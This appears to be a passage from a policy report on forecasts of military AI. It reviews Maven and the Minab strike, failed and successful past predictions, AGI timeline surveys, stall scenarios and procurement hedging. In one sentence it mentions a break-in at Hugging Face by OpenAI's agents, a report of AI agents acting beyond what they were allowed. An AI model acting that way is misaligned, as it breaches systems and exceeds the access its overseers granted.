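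Institutions sometimes move quickly, though. The Pentagon spread Maven faster than it repaired the data the software depends on. Maven had 20,000 users by 2025, and every American combatant command had licences by early 2026.

Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military*, by Tom Stefanick, gives a different but familiar reason for slow adoption, which is that enemies hide or falsify the data armed forces most need. He expects a "long, slow evolution". A determined minister could get units to share their spreadsheets within a year or two, but could not stop the enemy from jamming. To the extent Stefanick is right, reform inside the Pentagon will help with logistics and staff work much more than with finding hidden targets.

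CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (April 2025) lists three things for commanders to consider when judging whether decision-support software is likely to be useful. The software needs a clearly defined task that resembles what it was trained for, the data must be good enough to support its conclusions, and its users must understand its limits and their own tendency to trust it too much. CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance where and when staff may use the software, train and examine its operators, recertify units regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and record every incident.

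The second and third conditions were not met at Minab, where the data were wrong and some users misunderstood what Maven would check. An armed force could meet both with today's models. According to CSET, however, no amount of data can remove the uncertainty from a question such as what the enemy will do next, so a plan that needs to know the answer for certain will fail however much deep learning improves.

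## Earlier forecasts of AI progress and how they turned out

Governments, companies and researchers have been setting dates for intelligent machines for more than 40 years, and many of those dates have passed. The record gives some idea of how far to trust forecasts for the 2030s, provided that optimists and sceptics are judged in the same way, by comparing what they predicted, and by when, with what happened. Many sceptics gave no date, so their forecasts are hard to refute and of little use to a planner.

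### DARPA's plan of 1983

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed a new generation of computers that could see, understand speech and reason, at an estimated cost of $600 million for the first five years. It opened with an example from a recent conflict, in which one side had a radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in groups of four aircraft that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it had lost all four, and engineers took several days to correct the software. DARPA promised machines that would adapt to such surprises. Programmers had written the radar's rules by hand, so the weakness that sceptics now attribute to deep learning also affected earlier software.

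DARPA chose three military applications to drive the research: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help a naval commander manage a battle. The vehicle had the clearest targets. According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the plan called for 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. The vehicle averaged 3 km/h in 1985 and reached a top speed of 20 km/h in 1987. Off the road it managed 3.5 to 5 km/h, close to that year's target of 5 km/h, and completed about three-quarters of its runs. But its engineers had picked routes free of obstacles less than about two feet high, which its sensors could not detect.

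Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe how having to stage public demonstrations distorted the work. The contractor, Martin Marietta, could not risk an embarrassing failure, so it looked for existing techniques that would get the vehicle through the next demonstration instead of trying new ones from the universities. DARPA dropped the milestones in late 1987 and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The Army, its intended user, had shown little interest.

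Others soon reached the target speed. By 1991 ALVINN, a neural network that learned by watching a person drive, had steered a vehicle at more than 80 km/h. DARPA's planners had discounted neural networks. They had also estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 100 times what such vehicles had on board when the programme ended. That estimate covered detecting obstacles and landmarks as well as the road, but it was clearly too high for road following alone. The forecast of speed was only about a year too early, but the forecast of a vehicle that could scout 50 km of open country by itself was decades too early.

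The other applications had mixed results. DARPA cancelled the pilot's assistant after it produced some useful components. The battle-management work gave the Navy two planning and analysis programs that it used, and the Pacific Fleet helped improve them. Speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded the 1983 goals. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management* lists real-time understanding of speech with a 10,000-word vocabulary among those goals. Machine vision and expert systems, which had seemed the most promising technologies, disappointed most.

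DARPA spent just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 without achieving the general machine intelligence it had promised. Roland and Shiman blame poor integration of the parts as well as immature technology. Their account deserves some trust because they published it even after DARPA, which had commissioned it, withdrew its funding, though they never got full access to the agency's records. They also suggest that DARPA had to promise a lot to get the money from Congress. Its dates were therefore partly meant to win funding and are not a reliable guide to what its engineers expected.

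### A third of the force without crews

In 2000 Congress set a goal of making one-third of America's deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and one-third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The military missed both goals by a wide margin. In 2010 GAO, the audit office of Congress, listed the military's unmanned combat jet as a "Demonstration". The Navy landed one on an aircraft carrier in 2013 but later redirected the effort toward an unmanned tanker. No unmanned deep-strike aircraft is publicly known to be in American service.

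The ground vehicles did no better. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The Army had found unmanned vehicles useful for narrower jobs, such as disarming roadside bombs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2011) reports that an early package of small unmanned air and ground vehicles, sensors and networking equipment performed poorly and was unreliable in tests in September 2009. GAO found that most of the systems in the package had little or no military utility, and asked how they could have met many of their requirements and still be of so little use.

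These failures are weaker evidence about AI than they appear. The goal was for "unmanned" machines, so remotely controlled ones would have counted, and the armed forces bought many remotely piloted drones for surveillance and for strikes where nobody was likely to shoot them down. Cost, vulnerable radio links and the services' preference for crewed aircraft all contributed to the failures, so better image recognition in 2010 would have removed only some of the obstacles.

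### What the Pentagon told researchers to expect

The Pentagon's calls for research proposals show what its science offices hoped for, and occasionally contain a dated forecast. A 2021 call predicted that autonomous systems would do many cyber tasks "in 10 years", so that forecast isn't due until 2031. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes the prediction look likely to come true, but it is also an example of the unpredictable behaviour the call warned about.

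Other calls have proved less accurate. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* quotes one from 2020 that justified work on machine learning by "the success of autonomous cars on US roads", when those cars were still being tested in small, carefully chosen areas. The study also describes a DARPA project from 2010 for a "smart camera" that would recognise what people were doing, explain its conclusions and predict what they would do next. In 2022 DARPA asked for something similar, but with a human analyst working with the machine and correcting it. The second request suggests that the problem was harder than the first call implied, though a call is only an invitation, so repeating it doesn't amount to a failed forecast.

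### Forecasts of a wall

Sceptics have said several times that deep learning's progress was ending. Ilachinski (2020) collected recent warnings in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation CNA. François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI tests, wrote in 2018 that progress was the slowest in five years. The AI researcher Filip Piekniewski compared the coming "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen but impossible to date.

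Ilachinski had better evidence than these impressions, citing reviews that found little or no real progress in several fields. In information retrieval, the technology behind search engines, the best results dated from 2009. Simple methods beat 11 of 12 neural networks for recommending products or films. When researchers compared methods fairly in one kind of image matching, they found that accuracy had not improved since 2006. These reviews, and estimates by Thompson and colleagues of the cost of better image classifiers, led him to warn the Pentagon that deep learning might already have reached diminishing returns.

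Even if the reviews were all right about the fields they covered, it was wrong to infer from them that AI in general was stalling, because progress moved to large language models, which none of them had examined. A stall in several fields of AI at once is therefore poor evidence that the best general-purpose systems are stalling, though it may be good evidence about a military application that depends on one of those fields.

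The AI100 panel's September 2021 report suggested that deep learning's dominance might be ending. It gave no date, but five years later deep learning dominates the field more than ever.

Gary Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. The article was wrong if read as a forecast that progress would stop, but its forecast about reliability held up much better. Marcus argued that making models larger would not be enough to make them truthful or dependable, and in December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still make foolish mistakes and state falsehoods fluently. GPT-4 did both, and its successors still do, though less often. He also argued that progress would need hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols. Today's models write and run code to check their work, and people disagree about whether this counts as such a hybrid.

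In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pre-training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Sam Altman replied that "there is no wall". The loss figures OpenAI has since published support the reports, but Epoch's capability index kept rising, so AI as a whole had not stalled.

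In *The Department of Defense's Looming AI Winter*, two US Army officers, Losito and Anderson (2021), argued that the technology was ready but the Pentagon was unprepared to use it. They blamed a lack of expertise, too much bureaucracy, developers who never met the soldiers they worked for, and cheap attempts to add AI to old systems. They wrote that by 2025 the department would offer either more platitudes or real reports from commanders about how well AI worked. The winter did not come, and the Pentagon's use of Maven grew, but the strike on the school at Minab showed that their diagnosis of the department's problems was sounder than their forecast.

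### Forecasts with numbers

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had a group of paid forecasters predict the best scores on several tests in June 2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the actual score was 50.3%. They expected about 57% on the MMLU exam questions, and the actual score was 67.5%. Progress fell short of their forecast on only one test, which measured how well image networks handle images deliberately altered to fool them.

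The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022. It asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave an 8.6% chance that it would happen by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. The experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. Experts had also expected AI to take longer to master Go than it did.

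By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. It describes AI that outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the events they had described were on track. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model then scored about 75%.

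If everything in the scenario happened at 65% of the forecast speed, the 32 months from its publication to the end of 2027 would become 49, and superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029. This calculation is not a prediction, because a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development can't simply be stretched. The grades also cover only 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Even so, *AI 2027* shows that forecasts of benchmark scores can be too high as well as too low. It was also unusual in making predictions that others could check and in being followed by a published self-assessment.

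### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest civilian comparison to autonomous weapons, because both must perceive an uncontrolled environment and act in seconds, and their mistakes can kill. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course.

Ford and Tesla both missed the dates they announced for self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021, but it abandoned the project in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. General Motors' Cruise stopped operating in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors gave up on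 robotaxis the following year.

By about 2022 many people had written off driverless cars, and they were wrong too. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By late 2025 it had around 2,500 cars, and in early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The first public service came 15 years after the successful desert race, and reaching this size took about 20.

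Waymo reported that its cars, driving 127 million miles without a driver through September 2025, had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company made this comparison itself, but it publishes its data and methods. The distance is too short to show whether the cars also cause fewer deaths, because American drivers have only about 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles.

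A mature service can still fail in unusual conditions. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company said the cars could handle dark signals but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote human, and that a surge in requests made the answers too slow. Stopping is usually a safe way for a taxi to fail, but it is much worse for a combat vehicle under fire, which could not request confirmation if its radio link were jammed.

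Waymo also had advantages that an army lacks. It could map its streets in advance, choose cities with mild weather, test every day on the roads where it would operate, and suspend the service when something went wrong. Most other drivers wanted to avoid a crash. So the comparison probably makes autonomous weapons look easier to develop than they are, at least if they have to be as reliable as a taxi.

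### How far to trust each kind of forecast

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA: 80 km/h on roads | 1990 | A different vehicle did it by 1991 | Slightly early |
| DARPA: a vehicle that scouts open country by itself | About 1990 | Cancelled in 1988 | Decades early |
| DARPA: speech and language goals | Early 1990s | Met or exceeded | About right |
| Congress: a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2010 | None publicly known in 2026 | At least 16 years early |
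| Congress: a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Not met | At least 11 years early |
| Pentagon call: many cyber tasks autonomous | 2031 | Not yet due | Open |
| Ford: driverless cars in service | 2021 | Abandoned in 2022 | Too early |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 2020 | A small service in 2025 | Too early |
| Steinhardt's forecasters: 12.7% on MATH | 2022 | 50.3% | Far too low |
| Experts: 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold | 2025 | Achieved | Too low |
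| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | About 75% | Too high |
| AI100 and Marcus: deep learning near its limits | None | Rapid progress to 2026; still unreliable | Wrong about progress, partly right about reliability |
| Losito and Anderson: a Pentagon AI winter | 2025 | Use and spending rose | Too pessimistic |

Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores and expected machines to be dependable in the field sooner than they were, and the same person can make both mistakes.

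The pattern has exceptions. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about a benchmark. Steinhardt's forecasters were too optimistic about the one test that involved an attacker, which suggests that whether a task demands robustness matters more than whether the system is in a laboratory. The Navy's planning programs were fielded and worked within the life of the programme, but they advised people who could check the results, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The record therefore gives much more reason to distrust forecast dates for machines that act alone in uncontrolled surroundings than dates for software that helps a staff officer.

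However, the table contains only five deadlines for machines meant to operate by themselves or without a crew in the open: DARPA's scouting vehicle, the two goals set by Congress, and the promises by Ford and Musk. None was met. These are not a random sample, because people remember these forecasts for failing so badly, and Ford and Tesla were caught up in the same wave of enthusiasm. Even a random sample of five failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as low as 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%. Roland and Shiman put DARPA's failure rate at perhaps 85%, as one would expect of an agency that deliberately funds long shots.

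The older cases also predate modern deep learning. Strategic Computing relied on expert systems and on computers far slower than today's phones, so its failure is better evidence of how governments promise technology than of what neural networks can do. Waymo is the only case in which a company using deep learning kept spending until its cars worked on public roads, and one success after many missed dates is not enough to calculate how late the next success will be.

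## Forecasts for 2031 to 2036 and the plans that rest on them

Most published AI forecasts estimate when machines will match people at nearly all work. To judge the claim about military plans, we need to know whether AI will be dependable enough for particular jobs by 2031 or 2036. A forecast of human-level AI by 2050 hardly helps with this, because it is consistent with both steady progress and a stall from 2028 to 2035 followed by a recovery.

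### What the best-known forecasts ask

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish in six leading AI venues. It released its latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Anyone can post forecasts on the website Metaculus, and the figures below come from its question list of July 2026. The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*.

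| Forecaster | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that an AI system on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
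| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, other wording | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, two exams and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder Turing test, exams and a coding test, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
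| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 |

Forecasts differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' respondents gave dates 56 years apart for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people and when every occupation would become automatable, though the two should happen at about the same time. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Only about 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to.

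The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Given the 80% chance that it does, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly 20%. The experts also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

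Kokotajlo's date is the most closely tied to measured progress. The original model behind it used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, an automated coder would need. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The group's latest available update, August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its timelines slightly again. Someone planning a ten-year weapons programme should be wary of an estimate that can move by more than a year in a quarter.

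Nobody can yet check the accuracy of these forecasts, because none of the forecast dates has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, therefore rates specific dates as a weak signal. It rates the general shift towards earlier dates and the growth of compute and investment as strong signals. Language models drafted most of the study's text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

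None of these milestones matches a military requirement. A company might replace all its programmers with AI in 2028 while image recognition still missed most camouflaged launchers.

### Expectations of a slowdown

Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Their answer is about whether current approaches will lead to AGI, and it gives no date. Those approaches might never lead to AGI but still become good enough to fly a drone wingman.

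A newer but much smaller poll shows that doubts about current methods can go together with short timelines. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both views.

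Toby Ord has made the clearest forecast of a slowdown. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also expected higher spending on inference to keep time horizons rising for a while. He thought later gains from scaling would be smaller, maybe half as important as before, though someone might find a new way to scale. Rapid progress in 2026 is therefore consistent with his forecast, which can be tested against the models of 2027 and 2028.

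A reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, points out that effective compute would keep growing even if spending levelled off as a share of the economy. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware improves by a factor of 1.4, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

Whether that is rapid progress depends on which error one measures. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, that would take almost ten years. But his figure, like Coveney and Succi's, includes error due to the unpredictability of language itself. Halving only the reducible loss takes about 47 times as much compute, which would take less than three years at the same growth rate.

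### Has anyone forecast a stall?

Official scenarios include a stall but do not assign it a probability. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and decline to say which is most likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, presents the same four scenarios, according to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

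In the OECD's stall scenario, the best AI systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and have even odds of completing a software task that takes a person four hours. The low end of METR's estimate of this task length for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was already five hours, so this stall has not happened, at least in software. A stall could still begin later, from a higher level.

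The scenarios' forecasts for physical tasks are more relevant to weapons. By 2030, AI could control a simulated robot arm through tasks lasting about three minutes if progress stalled, or an hour if it only slowed. A self-driving car could go three hours without human help in a stall and ten hours in a slowdown. Hobbs and colleagues give two reasons to doubt a complete stall. Researchers will probably find some useful new algorithms by 2030, and scaling would still bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing.

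For comparison, they cite passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and levelled off at about 500 knots. Airliners have since become far safer without flying any faster, which makes the example stronger than they suggest. AI could likewise become more dependable during a stall if engineers spent those years testing and repairing systems whose peak abilities had stopped improving.

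Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, sees "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" but calls it "a minority scenario", according to Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. Bengio gave no percentage or date, so his view could fit a probability of 5% or 40%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was not asked about a stall, but its experts' median forecasts imply something close to one. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. That increase is about one and a quarter doublings. Spread over three to four years, each doubling would take two and a half years or more, compared with four months recently. Few of the experts can have intended to forecast such a slowdown, because they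 answered the questions separately and most of them probably replied before 8 May, when METR published its result for Claude Mythos, which already had an 80% horizon of just over three hours. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

The institute has also asked its panel about 2030, but the options were slow, moderate and rapid progress, with none for a stall. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) objects that even the slow option described something close to AGI. Panellists also had to predict which option their colleagues would choose, which is different from giving the probability of each.

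No public forecast appears to give the probability that deep learning will stall by 2031 or 2036, or that a military AI system will meet a given error rate by then. *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*, a Hamburg study, comes closest to forecasting the military error rate. It asked 30 experts how 12 technologies would develop in the United States, Russia and China until 2040. Harvard's Belfer Center has published a prediction that advances in deep learning will make targeting more accurate, but a buyer needs to know how accurate, in what conditions and by when.

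### What each outcome would mean for the plans

Without such forecasts, the effect on each kind of plan is a matter of judgement. In the table, "a stall" means one that starts in 2027 and lasts into the 2030s, and "continued progress" means progress at the pace of 2024 to 2026.

| Class of plan | Stall | Slowdown | Continued progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistants and aids to analysts | Useful as in 2026; better data and training still help | Gradually better | Much better; access to data and time to check set the limit |
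| Guidance to a target that a person has picked | Works, until the enemy finds countermeasures | Keeps up with some countermeasures | Works in more weather and terrain |
| Drone wingmen with human weapon release | Aircraft arrive, with autonomy close to that of 2026 | Aircraft arrive; some planned autonomy comes late | Software probably ready; testing may set the pace |
| Command networks with AI agents | Summaries and drafts; people check each step | Longer chains of checkable work by 2036 | Possible for routine work; doubtful where nobody can check the result |
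| Swarms that choose targets without a link, and learned decoy recognition | Shortfall almost certain | Shortfall likely in 2031 and quite possible in 2036 | Uncertain, because better averages have not brought resistance to attack |
| Completely autonomous targeting | Shortfall almost certain | Shortfall likely in 2036 | Uncertain, for the same reason |

Most of the plans with dates are in the upper rows, so a stall wouldn't necessarily delay their delivery, though some of the software could stay unfinished for years. For the last two rows, planners can't assume that even continued progress will be enough, because nobody knows whether five more years of it will fix the relevant weakness.

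### Data centres that need progress to pay

Investors have bet much more on continued progress than armed forces have. According to Landymore, the bank Morgan Stanley projected that spending on AI data centres would reach $2.9 trillion by 2028, and David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. If the buildings and chips lasted five years on average, their owners would have to earn about $580 billion a year to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity or staff. That is about nine times Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026.

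The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees with Cahn. He told the Guardian that the sums were large but not impossible, since the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year, and that AI could pay for itself by changing advertising, search and software. The four largest AI spenders are on course to spend more than $600 billion in 2026. His point about revenue is stronger, because a company can make money from today's models without AGI, and if progress stalled it could save on training new ones.

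A stall would therefore hurt investors who bet on AGI more than companies that sell ordinary services. Bengio fears a financial crash if progress stops, since many investors expect it to continue at the present pace. A crash would cut funding for new chips and experiments, so a short technical stall could turn into a long slowdown. This slowdown would quickly affect the Pentagon because it relies on new commercial models, but it might be able to hire engineers and rent computing capacity for less money.

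### The value of a lead

Some strategists expect an AI lead to bring decisive military advantage. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies could use a lead in powerful AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035-50*, published in December 2024 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, drew on crowd forecasts that put AI with human-like physical skills in 2032, and stressed that such dates were moving closer. In July 2026 Metaculus' forecast was October 2032, so the date had hardly moved if both forecasts refer to the same kind of system.

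A leading country's advantage depends on whether progress then continues steadily, stalls or accelerates. If time horizons double every four months, the best systems of a rival eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader's. If both keep advancing at that rate, the leader stays four times ahead. If the leader stalls, the rival catches up in eight months, well before most weapons based on the leader's models could enter service. The gap keeps growing only if progress accelerates because AI speeds up AI research.

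The argument for decisive advantage depends on rapid progress and on an armed force that can field new models before rivals catch up. Even that may not be enough, since, according to Carnegie, faster strikes did not bring strategic success in Iran.

Even a mistaken belief in decisive advantage can affect events, since each side may rush to deploy before the other. In a survey, 272 experts estimated a 16.6% chance that an AI arms race would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and a 21% chance for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. The researchers define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would count (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026). They also warn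 against adding the risks together, because the categories overlap.

Arms control would be more urgent if progress continued, because treaties take a long time. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before adopting it in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. At that pace, talks on autonomous weapons that began in 2027 would produce binding rules in the 2040s. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines took effect less than three years after the process began, but several major military powers did not join.

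A stall would give diplomats more time to agree on limits for future weapons, but it would not make existing ones safe. Armed forces could keep fielding systems that fail against camouflage or deception, with no better models to replace them. Rules on testing, and on where and when commanders may use such systems, are worth having in every scenario in the table.

### An invented programme with three conditions

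Plans usually depend on several things going right at once. Take an invented drone programme that needs all of the following by 2031:

- The manufacturer delivers on time (probability 0.8).
- Image recognition becomes reliable enough (0.6).
- Testers approve the weapon (0.7).

If these events are independent, the programme's probability of success is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336, so it will probably fail even though each event is more likely than not.

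The conditions may not be independent, though. If the weapon always met the other two conditions whenever recognition was good enough, the chance of success would rise to 60%, the probability of the least likely condition. If the conditions worked against one another as much as possible, for instance because constant software changes left testers too little time, the chance would fall to 10%. The three probabilities are consistent with any value from 10% to 60%.

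A shared cause is more realistic than either extreme. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI boom continues. The three probabilities are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.9 if it does, and 0.65, 0.35 and 0.5 if it doesn't. They still average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, but the programme now succeeds 42% of the time overall. Its chance of success is 73% if the boom continues and 11% if it doesn't.

That is good for this programme but bad for a ministry with ten like it. If everything were independent, the chance that all ten failed would be under 2%. If the boom is a shared cause and the programmes are otherwise independent, the chance is about 15%. Ten programmes that all need better image recognition therefore spread risk much less than they appear to in a budget.

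### Preparing for progress that may not come

People who want governments to prepare for rapid progress usually argue that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. In Sarma and colleagues' summary, a country that prepares too early has only bought test facilities and expertise ahead of time, while one that prepares too late may face dangerous systems without safeguards and lose ground to rivals. They also give the opposing argument that money spent on speculative risks is not available for present needs, and that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any expense.

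The reply is stronger for weapons than for test facilities. If an army cancels crewed vehicles because it expects autonomous ones, and the autonomous ones fail, it will be short of both. Its commanders will then be under pressure to field the autonomous vehicles anyway.

A second invented example shows when a partial commitment makes sense. Each figure is how much worse a choice turns out, in billions of dollars, than the best choice in hindsight.

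| Choice in 2027 | If AI becomes good enough | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the whole force now | 0 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Collect data, build a test range and buy a few | 2.4 | 0.4 |

If p is the probability that AI becomes good enough, the average cost is 2(1 − p) for buying the whole force, 10p for doing nothing and 0.4 + 2p for the partial commitment. The partial commitment is cheapest when p is between 5% and 40%. Above 40%, the army should buy the whole force, and below 5% it should do nothing. A planner who can only put p at roughly 10 to 35% can still choose the partial commitment, and hardly needs a better forecast of AGI.

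Several real measures work like the third row. A ministry can buy aircraft whose computers and software it can replace later, order them in batches that depend on test results, and keep a version that works with hand-written rules or a human operator. It can also store labelled sensor data, which would be useful with any learning method. Cummings recommends wider partnerships for testing AI in weapons, which would show sooner whether a system was failing. These measures have drawbacks even if progress continues, since replaceable parts add weight and small batches raise the price of each aircraft.

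Planners also have to decide in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines if AI alone completes software projects that take several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. They advise against automatic responses, because AI has passed many supposed thresholds without anyone agreeing on what they meant. For a weapon, the most useful signal is its error rate against an opponent who adapts. A programme that starts at one error in 100 in 2026 and needs one in 10,000 by 2031 has to cut its errors by a factor of 2.5 every year, reaching about one in 630 by 2028. If testers find one in 400 that year, errors have halved annually, but this is slower than the plan requires, and the ministry should postpone the large order or restrict the weapon to easier conditions.
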